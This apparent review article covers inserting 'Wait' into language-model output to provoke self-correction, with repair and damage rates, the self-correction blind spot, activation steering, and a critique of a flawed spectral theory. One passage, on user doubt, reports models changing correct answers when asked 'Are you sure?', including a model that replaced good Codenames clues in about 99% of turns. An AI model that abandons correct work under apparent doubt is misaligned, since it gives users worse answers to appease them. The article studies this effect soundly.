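### Inserting "Wait" after a correct step

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how inserting "wait" affects correct reasoning. Their study is mainly about how models come to use the word, but it includes an insertion experiment that, unlike Tsui's comparison of markers, uses a neutral filler.

The researchers used OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from many stages of training. They selected 300 partial solutions from its answers to mathematics problems, all of which were correct so far and which the model had originally continued without revising. They added "Wait,", "Hold on,", "Hmm,", "Okay,", "Next," or nothing to the end of each, and generated four continuations. A language model that was not shown the inserted word then judged whether the first three sentences of each continuation revised the last step.

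The table gives the share of continuations that the judge counted as revisions. The base model is OLMo-3 before reinforcement learning, and the last checkpoint is the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Text after a correct step | Base model | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Okay," | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
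| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |

By this measure, "Wait," led to more revision of correct steps than "Next," did, by 6.7 points in the base model and 15.3 points at the last checkpoint. The two neutral words made little difference, so the effect probably comes from words that express doubt rather than from insertion in general. A second judge also found more revision after "Wait," at the last checkpoint, but by only about 6 points. In the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which almost never writes "wait" unprompted, the first judge found a difference of 36.2 points.

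A revision does little harm if the model ends up with the same value. According to the judge's labels, the model rarely replaced a correct value with a wrong one after "Wait,". The rate was at most 1.3% at any checkpoint in the table or in a parallel series from another version of OLMo-3. These labels cover only the first three sentences, so they don't show how often the final answer changed.

Kou and colleagues also planned a measure that used a program instead of a judge to check whether the continuation restated the quantity from the last step with a different value. The program could use only 128 of the 300 partial solutions, because the others didn't end in an equation it could read. At the last checkpoint, "Wait," changed values no more often than "Next," (a difference of −1.2 points, 95% interval −4.5 to 2.0). In the Qwen2.5-32B base model, the program flagged 3.8% of continuations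 after each word.

This experiment is not evidence that "Wait" leaves correct answers unchanged, although a heading in the appendix presents the null result as a finding. The program used to detect changed values failed its own check. When another language model reviewed 50 of the continuations that the program had flagged, it confirmed a changed value in only 5. The program had also missed all 19 of the judged revisions in which that reviewer did find a changed value. Kou and colleagues therefore call the null result uninformative and the insertion test inconclusive.

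### What human readers found

The judge also did poorly. Ten people with PhD-level training labelled 40 of the continuations without seeing the judge's labels, and settled each label through discussion. Agreement between the judge and this panel was 0.3 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was below the threshold Kou and colleagues had set in advance.

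The judge recognised only 26.8% of the continuations that the panel called revisions, but it correctly labelled 93.9% of the others as not revisions. If it missed revisions equally often after every word, "Wait," causes more revision than the table shows. If it missed them more often after some words than others, the comparison between words could be wrong in either direction. Forty labelled examples are too few to tell which is the case.

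In a separate audit in the same study, the main judge got a trend backwards. The panel labelled 60 sentences from the base model and from a late stage of reinforcement learning, and the researchers weighted the results to represent each model's output. The share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to the panel, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to the main judge, because it labelled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. Its agreement with the panel on individual sentences was still respectable, at 0.64. A second judge, with agreement of 0.71, got the direction right.

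The audited sentences did not come from the insertion experiment, so the audit doesn't overturn the judged effect of "Wait,". But it does mean that a judge's agreement with people on most examples isn't enough reason to trust its count of "revisions". When the task has a known answer, an operator can avoid this problem by comparing the final answers before and after the insertion.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether a model writes "Wait" more often after an error. They gave it pairs of partial solutions, identical except that one contained an arithmetic error, and counted how often it wrote the word within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, it did so in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of cases without one. The model's own "wait" is therefore an imperfect sign of an error. When an operator inserts the word after every answer, it no longer indicates anything about whether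 the answer is wrong.

### Repairs against damage

Whether the insertion helps overall depends on three quantities. The error rate e is the share of answers that are wrong to begin with. The repair rate r is the share of those wrong answers that the intervention makes right, and the damage rate d is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The change in accuracy is then:

change = e × r − (1 − e) × d

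*Correction and Corruption* (2026) calls the same two rates correction and corruption, and notes that a study by Liu and Meng calls them the Error Correction Rate and the Error Introduction Rate.

Suppose a model gets 100 out of 1,000 answers wrong, and "Wait" damages 18 (2%) of the 900 right ones. At a repair rate of 30%, the model fixes 30 wrong answers, for a net gain of 12 answers, or 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. At a repair rate of 8%, which is within the range of Tsui's results for models' own errors, it fixes only 8, and accuracy falls by 1.0 point. The 2% is made up for illustration, because these experiments don't give a reliable damage rate for "Wait".

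The break-even error rate is the one at which repairs and damage cancel out. Setting e × r equal to (1 − e) × d and solving for e gives:

e* = d ÷ (r + d)

Inserting "Wait" raises accuracy if the model's error rate is above the break-even rate and lowers it if the error rate is below. If the intervention makes 2% of correct answers wrong, the break-even error rate is 2/32, or 6.25%, when it corrects 30% of wrong answers, and 2/10, or 20%, when it corrects 8%. A model that is wrong 10% of the time therefore gains accuracy in the first case and loses it in the second.

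The formula also gives the highest damage rate an operator can accept. For a model with a 10% error rate and a repair rate between 4.3% and 10.8%, that limit is between about 0.5% and 1.2%. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, the judged rate of false revisions was at most 1.3%, which is too close to this range to settle whether "Wait" would help. That rate also depends on a judge that missed most revisions.

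The condition is stricter for a more accurate model. If only 2% of answers are wrong, there are 49 right answers for every wrong one, so the repair rate has to be more than 49 times the damage rate. An intervention that helps on hard questions can therefore hurt on easy ones even if neither rate changes.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each of the two rates into two factors, for a system in which a detector flags suspect claims and supplies a reference value for each correction. The repair rate is the chance that the detector flags a wrong claim, multiplied by the chance that the model then corrects it. The damage rate is the chance that the detector flags a correct claim, multiplied by the chance that the model then makes it wrong. Inserting "Wait" after every answer is equivalent to using a detector that flags everything, including every correct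 answer. It also supplies no reference value, and according to the paper, a model without one has almost no chance of correcting an obscure fact it never learned, however reliably the detector flags the error.

### Full reviews of finished answers

Studies have measured how often models correct wrong answers, and how often they make correct ones wrong, when a longer prompt asks them to review a finished answer. Those rates don't apply to inserting a single word in an unfinished turn, but they show that rechecking can lead to a net gain or a net loss in correct answers.

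In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested such a review on college-level materials science questions. Five models without long reasoning, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, each answered 1,025 text-only questions, looked for issues in their answers, and then revised them. The review turned 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right, lowering overall accuracy by 2.1 percentage points.

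Of the correct answers that became wrong, 69.6% did so because the model "corrected" a problem that didn't exist. Another 8.7% came from needless changes to rounding or precision, and 6.9% from new calculation errors. When an answer started wrong and stayed wrong, the model repeated its original answer in 56.1% of cases.

The loss was 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. The formula predicts this pattern if repair and damage rates are similar across difficulty levels, because easy questions have more right answers that can be damaged and fewer wrong ones that can be repaired.

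In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their own answers to logic problems, hard reasoning tasks, expert-level exam questions and word games. The review improved the models' pooled results on every benchmark.

The gains were largest on SAT, where the review removed an average of 65.66% of the errors. These problems require finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires evaluating the formula. On BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, sub-tasks whose answers are easier for a model to verify also tended to gain more, although the ratings of ease came from language models.

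Stav and colleagues report the changes as shares of all questions. For six of their results and for the materials science questions, the table converts these to repair rates (the share of initially wrong answers that were corrected) and damage rates (the share of initially right answers that became wrong). The rates for the materials science questions are approximate. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, from which they used multiple-choice questions without images.

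| Task and model | Error rate before | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even error rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 74% | 0% | 0% | +18.0 |
| SAT, Mistral Large | 65% | 50% | 6% | 11% | +30.3 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 25% | 3% | 12% | +1.1 |
| BBEH multiple choice, DeepSeek V3.1 | 61% | 11% | 8% | 42% | +3.8 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 38% | 66% | −0.5 |
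| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 12% | 77% | 86% | +2.5 |
| Materials science, five models | 33% | 14% | 10% | 42% | −2.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears three times, with damage rates from 0% to 77%. The rate evidently isn't fixed for a given model, so a rate measured on one task is a poor guide to another. On HLE, the model lost about three quarters of its right answers and still gained 2.5 points in accuracy, because it had so few right answers to lose. Many of those were probably lucky guesses among the options. An operator who looked only at the gain in accuracy would miss these losses, and the same review could sharply reduce accuracy on a task where the model usually knows the answer.

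DeepSeek V3.1 on BBEH and the five models on materials science have nearly the same break-even rate, about 42%. The review helped on BBEH and hurt on materials science mainly because DeepSeek V3.1's first answers on BBEH were wrong much more often.

### Doubt from a user, and repeated review

A user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking for a very short review. As with "Wait" in a user's message, the model may respond to the apparent doubt instead of checking its work. Stav and colleagues note that earlier studies had identified risks including answers that waver under review and revisions biased by the prompt.

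The share of answers a model changes after such a question is not enough to judge the effect. A model that changes 10% of its answers may be correcting errors, replacing correct answers with wrong ones, or swapping one wrong answer for another. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider. It replaced good clues as well as bad ones, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

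Asking again doesn't necessarily help either. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy rarely kept rising after the first one or two rounds of review and often went up and down, as models fixed one mistake and later introduced another.

The repair rate r and the damage rate d explain why. If both stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards r ÷ (r + d), where each round damages as many answers as it repairs. The error rate at that point is the break-even rate from the earlier formula. At the example's 2% damage rate, a model that starts at 90% accuracy would rise towards 93.75% if the repair rate were 30%, but fall towards 80% if it were 8%. Accuracy would approach 100% only if there were no damage, a special case that *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) works out. Real repair rates probably fall after the first round,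 since the errors that remain are the ones the model has already failed to fix.

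## Explanations for the effect

Repair and damage rates measure how an insertion changes a model's answers, but not why a single word has any effect. An explanation has to account for why the model rarely starts correcting its own text but often completes a correction after somebody else has written the first word.

It helps to write the two parts separately. Let W be the event that the model's next word after an error is a correction marker. Then:

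P(repair | error) = P(W | error) × P(repair | error, W) + P(no W | error) × P(repair | error, no W)

Suppose a model writes a marker such as "Wait" after 10% of its errors, and repairs 75% of errors when it has written one and 20% when it hasn't. Its overall repair rate is 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 25.5%. If an inserted marker works as well as one the model chose to write, inserting "Wait" after every error would raise the rate to 75%. It may work less well, because a model may write "Wait" mostly after errors it can easily fix.

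Explanations based on training data or the role header mainly concern why "Wait" is rare. Another explanation is that "Wait" triggers learned patterns of revision, which would explain what the model does after the word. These explanations can all be true at once. The main alternative to the revision explanation is that the choice of word hardly matters and the model only needs to keep writing.

### Few corrections in the training examples

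Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant partly through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. If those replies almost never contain a mistake followed by a correction, this training does little to raise the probability of "Wait" after the model's own text. If this explanation is right, corrections should be rare in the data for ordinary models and common in the data for reasoning models, and adding them to the training data should shrink the blind spot.

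Tsui checked the first prediction by counting sentences that begin with a correction marker, such as "Wait", "But", "However", "No" or "Hmm", in eight public training sets. The first five sets in the table are ordinary instruction data, and reasoning models generated the last three.

| Training set | Examples | Median markers per example | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
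| OpenAssistant | 9,846 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1,001,551 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Infinity-Instruct | 7,449,106 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 939,344 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 349,317 | 30 | 202 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1,200,000 | 170 | 278 | 326 |

About 5% to 10% of the ordinary examples contain at least one marker, compared with at least 99% of those in the two largest reasoning sets. These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat because they are per example, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary replies. Some markers also have nothing to do with errors. Even so, a typical ordinary example has no marker.

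Tsui suggests that the people who write and rate example replies prefer a polished answer to one that contains a mistake and its correction, and that models reproduce this bias when they generate training data. OpenAssistant, a dataset written by people, has about the same counts as the datasets that rely on model output. This fits his suggestion, but he did not test it.

The models' replies follow the same pattern as the data. The models wrote 179.5% more correction markers after external errors than after internal ones on GSM8K-SC, and 73.6% more on PRM800K-SC. They showed no such increase on the trivial SCLI5 questions, where they could give the right answer directly. Two reasoning models usually began their successful corrections of internal errors on GSM8K-SC with "Wait": QwQ-32B in 72.5% of cases and phi-4-reasoning-plus in 67.7%.

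A model trained on reasoning traces also did much better on the object-tracking task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on such traces, recovered from 95.0% of internal errors and 97.3% of external ones. Its blind spot was 2%, compared with 86% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size. On logical deduction its blind spot was 23%, half that of Llama 3.3 70B. The model learned long step-by-step working from the traces as well as correction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to correct.

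The explanation is incomplete, partly because Tsui counted markers in the assistant's replies but not how often the same examples show an assistant correcting a user. The blind spot is a difference between those two situations, and the counts cover only one of them.

Second, the Qwen3 models show that exposure to corrections isn't enough. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B writes "wait" 3.03 times per 1,000 tokens on mathematics problems, so it has learned to use the word. Yet with reasoning mode off, it recovered from only 0.4% of the internal errors in SCLI5. According to Tsui, turning reasoning mode on removes most of the blind spot in the Qwen3 models, although the weights stay the same. The models seem to have learned to correct themselves in one format and to answer directly in the other.

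### Training on 5,306 corrections

Adding corrections to a model's training data and measuring the blind spot again tests the explanation more directly. Tsui fine-tuned a model for two passes over 5,306 traces in which an error is followed by its correction. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The blind spot fell by 76.0% without any inserted word.

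The ratio overstates this result because accuracy on external errors also fell on two of the three datasets. External accuracy is the denominator in the blind-spot formula, so a model can improve its score by getting worse at correcting users' errors. If a model's external accuracy dropped to the level of its internal accuracy, its blind spot would be 0 even if it corrected no more of its own errors than before.

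Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on GSM8K-SC was 1.9% on internal errors and 65.2% on external ones, a blind spot of 0.971. Fine-tuning reduced the blind spot to 0.347, or to about 0.44 if measured against the original external accuracy. These figures imply that internal accuracy rose to roughly 37% while external accuracy fell to roughly 56%. The blind spot therefore shrank by 64% under Tsui's formula, or by about 55% with external accuracy held at its original value, so most of the reduction came from higher internal accuracy.

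Fine-tuning on traces can also change more than the model's tendency to correct itself. For instance, the model may write longer replies or become less likely to stop after a short answer. Tsui's control is meant to separate these effects by removing the correction content from the training traces. Only the difference between the control and the full training can be attributed to the corrections, so the 76.0% alone doesn't measure their contribution.

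Even a clean result would show only that adding corrections to the training data can remove the blind spot. It wouldn't prove that a lack of corrections caused the blind spot, since training can also teach a habit that overrides some other cause. It also wouldn't explain why inserting "Wait" works without changing any weights. The two findings are compatible if ordinary training leaves a model able to complete a correction but unlikely to begin one.

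### The role header and the model's internal state

A model responds differently to the same sentence when the chat template assigns it to the user. Perhaps the model represents who is speaking, and this representation makes it correct fewer errors in its own text. If so, changing the representation should restore some of the missing corrections without changing any words in the conversation.

To test this, Tsui looked inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each token, a model of this kind maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Tsui recorded these numbers at the last token of each planted error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. He then averaged the difference over all N items:

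d = (1/N) × Σ (h_internal − h_external)

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer. The wording of the error is the same in both cases, so what remains after averaging should mostly reflect the conversational role. Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. He computed it separately on his datasets, and from the middle layers onward the results were more similar to each other than chance would predict. The direction therefore isn't specific to one kind of question.

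He then steered the models by adding α × d to the residual stream of a single layer at the last error token. A negative α moves the internal case toward the external one. As a control, he added a random direction of the same size. The table gives accuracy after internal errors, with the direction from GSM8K-SC used throughout.

| Model and dataset | No steering | α = −3 | α = −5 | Random direction, α = −3 | External error |
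|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-SC | 1.9% | 25.8% | 31.4% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRM800K-SC | 2.0% | 13.4% | 12.3% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SCLI5 | 13.6% | 48.6% | 27.3% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K-SC | 19.0% | 31.4% | 60.8% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM800K-SC | 14.1% | 20.5% | 26.6% | 14.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCLI5 | 55.9% | 63.3% | 66.4% | 59.8% | 68.2% |

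On GSM8K-SC, the strongest steering closed 47% of the gap between internal and external errors for Llama and 59% for Qwen. Random directions had almost no effect there. Steering Llama the opposite way at the same strength reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. This is good evidence that the direction affects whether the model corrects an error, rather than just correlating with correction.

The SCLI5 results are weaker. For Qwen at α = −5, steering in the opposite direction gave 72.4% accuracy, better than the 66.4% from the direction that was supposed to help. For Llama at α = −3, the random direction lowered accuracy from 13.6% to zero. Tsui measures the effect as accuracy with the real direction minus accuracy with the random one, so the reported effect is 48.6 points, although the gain over the unsteered model was 35.0.

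There is also some doubt about what the direction represents. Because the role label and the error's position change together, Tsui limits his claim to "conversational role" and doesn't say that the model recognises its own authorship. *The Self-Correction Illusion* keeps a wrong claim byte-for-byte identical and changes only the role it appears under, such as the agent's own thought, a user's message or a tool's output. It reports higher correction rates when the claim is attributed to an outside source, which supports the view that the label matters.

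But the role direction can't account for most of the effect of "Wait". Appending the word shifted the two models along the direction by only −0.09 and −0.01, while steering used shifts of −1 to −5 on the same scale. With steering of −1, over ten times the larger of those two shifts, Llama scored 1.8% on PRM800K-SC, compared with 19.4% with "Wait". Qwen scored 15.6% with the same steering and 44.2% with "Wait". The word evidently gets the models to correct errors without making them represent the text internally as if a user had written it.

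### Where models learn to write "wait"

People who write "wait" in the middle of an explanation often then change something they have just said. A model that has learned this pattern should be more likely to revise its answer after the word appears in its text, even if someone else inserted it. Tsui interprets his results this way, and he found that models that wrote more words like this after the inserted "Wait" also tended to gain more accuracy. If this explanation is right, words that express doubt should work better than neutral ones, and the effect should depend on how the word is used in the model's training data.

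Kou and colleagues compared 120 versions of models at different stages of training to find out whether models discover "wait" during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, or learn it from text they were trained on. In the table, a model counts as using the word if it writes it at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

| Training route | Models that use "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
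|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning directly on a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that already uses it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already uses it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

Intermediate versions of OLMo-3 7B, published by its developers, show that the model started writing "wait" often in the stage after pretraining, when its training data included reasoning traces. The rate rose from at most 0.04 uses per 1,000 tokens during pretraining to 4.03 after that stage. It was 4.9 in the finished base model, and reinforcement learning on mathematics then raised it to 12.4.

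Models can also become very good at mathematics without using "wait". Reinforcement learning raised Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's score on a standard set of problems from 10.8% to 91.4%, although the low starting score partly reflects an unsuitable prompt format. The model wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. In another run, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to use the word by fine-tuning it on 512 traces. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from 41.0% to 77.6% and removed "wait" from its output completely.

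The origin of the word explains why some models write it, but it can't fully explain why inserting "Wait" works. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B writes "wait" at most 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens on five benchmarks, yet in Tsui's test inserting the word tripled the instruction-tuned version's accuracy on PRM800K-SC. A model can evidently respond to a word it almost never produces. It may have learned what follows "wait" from ordinary text such as dialogue and forum posts, but counting how often the model writes the word cannot test that.

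Some of Tsui's comparisons suggest that the lack of "Wait" as a first word accounts for much of the difference between ordinary models and their reasoning counterparts on planted errors. Averaged over his three datasets, phi-4 reached 70.4% with "Wait", and phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started from the same model, reached 70.7% without it. DeepSeek-V3-0324 reached 91.8% with "Wait", and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 reached 90.8% without it. These comparisons don't cover problems in which the hard part is finding a solution.

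### How well "wait" signals an error

If "wait" in a model's own text usually follows a mistake, the model may treat an inserted "Wait" as evidence of one. Kou and colleagues measured this link with the pairs of partial solutions described earlier, which differ only in an injected arithmetic error. They counted the word as a hit when it appeared soon after an error and as a false alarm when it appeared after a correct step.

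Looking at hits alone would be misleading, because a model that wrote "wait" after every step would never miss an error. The researchers therefore used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model writes the marker equally often after errors and correct steps. A higher d′ means the marker separates the two better. A lower criterion c means the model writes the marker more readily overall.

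In the base version of OLMo-3, the word "wait" had a hit rate of 47.1% and a false-alarm rate of 19.9%, which gives a d′ (the difference between the z values of the two rates) of about 0.77. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%, and d′ was 1.29. The model's use of "wait" became more sensitive to errors, but the model also used the word more often when nothing was wrong.

The main analysis counted any revision marker, including "hmm" and "actually". Here d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09, and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24. These values imply that hits rose from about 57% to 78% and false alarms from about 35% to 38%.

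A marker can be a fairly good alarm by these measures and still follow correct steps most of the time. Suppose 10% of a model's steps are wrong. At the final rates for "wait", the share of alarms that follow an error is:

(0.10 × 0.737) ÷ (0.10 × 0.737 + 0.90 × 0.254) = 24%

About three in four uses of "Wait" would then follow a correct step, where the right continuation is to check the step and confirm it. If the model has learned both to confirm and to revise after "Wait", it may do either when the word is inserted after a wrong answer. That could be one reason "Wait" leaves so many of the harder errors uncorrected, though nobody has shown this directly.

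The strength of the signal also depends on the training recipe. In another version of OLMo-3 that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised d′ only from 0.82 to 1.02. In a larger model with 32 billion parameters, d′ fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.86. All these figures cover only injected arithmetic errors.

The alarm test measures what comes before "wait", but the effect of inserting the word depends on what comes after it, and the two could have different causes. A model might detect an error internally and then write "wait" as a result, in which case inserting the word wouldn't necessarily make the model detect an error. Kou and colleagues cite suggestive evidence for this from Boppana and colleagues, who used probes, small programs trained to read a model's internal state. They found that turning points in the written reasoning occur where the probes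 register a change in the answer the model favours.

In one cited study, suppressing markers such as "Wait" only slightly reduced the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the word itself does not cause most of the effect, although a reasoning model can also begin a revision in many other ways, such as with "Let me check". An ordinary model that is about to end its turn is not already starting a revision in another way, so the word may matter more there.

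### Keeping the model from stopping

An inserted word, whatever its meaning, keeps the model writing. This could help by giving the model another chance to state the right answer and by giving it more computation. Each new token requires another pass through the network and lets the model write down intermediate results. If this explains the whole gain, "Next", "Okay" or any other word should work as well as "Wait".

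The strongest evidence for this account is that many of the failures were empty replies. In the first version of his paper, Tsui reports that some models, including Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small, often ended their turn without adding anything to the planted error. He counts these replies as failures. The SCLI5 questions require almost no computation, yet these three models recovered from between 0.4% and 13.6% of internal errors on them. A model that can add 1 and 1 may only need to continue writing to correct such an error.

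Empty replies may also account for part of the measured blind spot. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new turn, which chat models hardly ever leave empty. If the error is in its own turn, the reply already contains text, so the model may stop without writing anything more. The steering results don't rule this out, because a change in the internal state could raise accuracy just by making the end-of-turn token less likely.

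Other results are harder to explain by continuation alone. The correction markers "Wait", "But" and "However" all make the model continue, yet on GSM8K-SC the advantage of "Wait" over the other two is about 30% of its total gain, so at least some of the effect depends on the word. The cause of the rest is unclear because "But" and "However" can also introduce an objection. Their success is consistent both with learned revision and with the idea that any continuation helps.

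On PRM800K-SC, the hardest dataset, the three models that Tsui names as examples of those with many empty replies gained an average of 29 points from "Wait", while the other eleven gained 31. If escaping an empty reply were the main benefit, the three would probably have gained more than the others. This is only a rough check, because the other eleven may include models with many empty replies, and the three differ from the rest in ability.

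### A test that separates meaning from continuation

Kou and colleagues inserted neutral words only after correct steps, where there was nothing to fix. Inserting a neutral word after planted errors would be more informative, but "Next," prompts the model to move on, so it may discourage a correction the model would otherwise have made. That would make "Wait" look more effective than it is.

A fuller test would add a condition in which the software inserts no word and only blocks the end-of-turn token. The block would have to last for the first 20 or so tokens, because if it covered only the first, the model could write a line break and then stop.

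| Condition after the planted error | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| No insertion, and the model may stop | Starting point |
| No insertion, and the software blocks the end-of-turn token | The model has to continue |
| "Next," or "Okay," | A word that doesn't suggest a mistake |
| "Wait," | A word that suggests a mistake |

If accuracy with the blocked token were close to accuracy with "Wait", the benefit would come from making the model continue. If the first three rows gave similar results and "Wait" did much better, the benefit would come from the word's meaning. The cause could well differ between datasets, with continuation explaining most of the gain on SCLI5 and the word mattering more on problems that need several steps.

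"Wait" may also lead a model to write a longer continuation than "Next," does, and the extra text could produce the better answer. Recording the length of each reply and repeating the test with a fixed number of tokens would show whether "Wait" still has an advantage when the amount of computation is equal. Tsui's check with a higher length limit doesn't settle this, because a higher limit allows a model to write more but doesn't make it do so.

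This distinction affects which intervention to choose. If continuing the solution is enough, a neutral instruction to finish it might correct the same errors while raising less doubt about correct answers. If the meaning of "Wait" matters, the corrections come from the doubt it raises, and an operator can't get them without risking that the model will also doubt correct answers.

### A spectral theory that fails

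*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, July 2026) proposes a mathematical theory meant to explain both the blind spot and the effect of "Wait". It treats an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state that grows or shrinks as the model writes. The growth depends on ρ, the spectral radius of the matrix that carries the disturbance forward. Roughly, applying the matrix repeatedly makes a disturbance die out if ρ is below 1 and can make it grow if ρ is above 1.

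The theory has two central claims. A model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and a correction marker works exactly when its strength κ, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold:

κ > κ*, where κ* = (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

The proof of the second claim leads to the opposite inequality. Petrova and Vejsiu assume that a marker changes the relevant growth factor from ρ to ρ + κ(1 + ρ), and that correction requires the new value to be below 1. Solving ρ + κ(1 + ρ) < 1 for κ gives κ < (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ), so a marker works only if it is weak enough. Petrova and Vejsiu then state that κ has to be above the threshold, which doesn't follow.

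The stated version fails even without the proof, because the two claims are incompatible. Wherever the theory predicts a blind spot, ρ is at least 1 and the threshold is zero or negative. For Llama 3 8B, Petrova and Vejsiu give ρ = 1.31, so κ* = −0.31 ÷ 2.31, or about −0.13. Any marker with a strength above zero passes this test, including "Next" or a comma. Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call the threshold "vacuous" when ρ ≥ 1. To show that "Wait" passes, they compare its strength of 0.243 with the threshold of 0.026 for ρ = 0.95, but their theory predicts no blind spot at that value.

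In Tsui's experiment, internal and external errors are both fixed text that the tested model did not write, and the model reads both in the same way. The account of why the two differ therefore has a similar problem, because it assumes that an external error reaches the model as fixed text while an internal error is a disturbance in the model's state.

The reported measurements do not support the theory either. Petrova and Vejsiu give a blind spot of 64.5% without intervention, which they describe as a result across four models. But the rates they list for those models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. Their 64.5% equals Tsui's average for 14 other models, and their 6.9% with "Wait" equals that average after the 89.3% reduction he reports. The match with his result therefore does not independently support the theory or the effect.

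## Repeated insertion in models trained to reason

Reasoning models already write "wait" often and have little or no blind spot for an inserted "wait" to remove. Tsui measured a blind spot of −3% on GSM8K-SC and −5% on PRM800K-SC for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, compared with 69% and 32% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek started from. The 8B version is a partial exception, with almost no blind spot on PRM800K-SC but a 49% blind spot on the trivial SCLI5 questions.

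A model trained to reason has usually had many chances to correct itself by the time it stops, so an operator who adds "Wait" hopes that even more reasoning will find something it missed.

### How close "Wait" comes to reasoning training

Tsui compared ordinary models, the same models with "Wait" inserted, and their reasoning counterparts without it. The table gives accuracy after internal errors, averaged over the three datasets. For the Qwen3 models, the counterpart is the same model with its reasoning mode on.

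| Ordinary model | No insertion | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1-0528) |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% (phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

On average, "Wait" raises accuracy from 25% to 83%, compared with 85% for the reasoning counterparts. Only Qwen3-32B scores well below its counterpart. Two of the values with "Wait" are slightly lower than averages Tsui gives elsewhere (91.8% for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 70.4% for phi-4), but this doesn't affect the comparison. If Tsui's limit of 1,024 tokens also applied to the reasoning models, it may have lowered their scores, since they tend to write much more than that.

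The Qwen3 rows give the best-controlled comparison because every column uses the same weights. Tsui notes that training both modes together didn't remove the blind spot that appears when reasoning mode is off.

Inserting "Wait" is unlikely to replace reasoning training. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a prompt to make Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 25.3% on the 2024 problems and from 66.7% to 20.0% on the 2025 ones. They didn't test "Wait" with the reasoning skipped, but the loss is far larger than any gain from inserting the word on such problems. Tsui's planted text already gives the model an attempted solution, but on a new competition problem the model has to find a method first.

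### Budget forcing and s1

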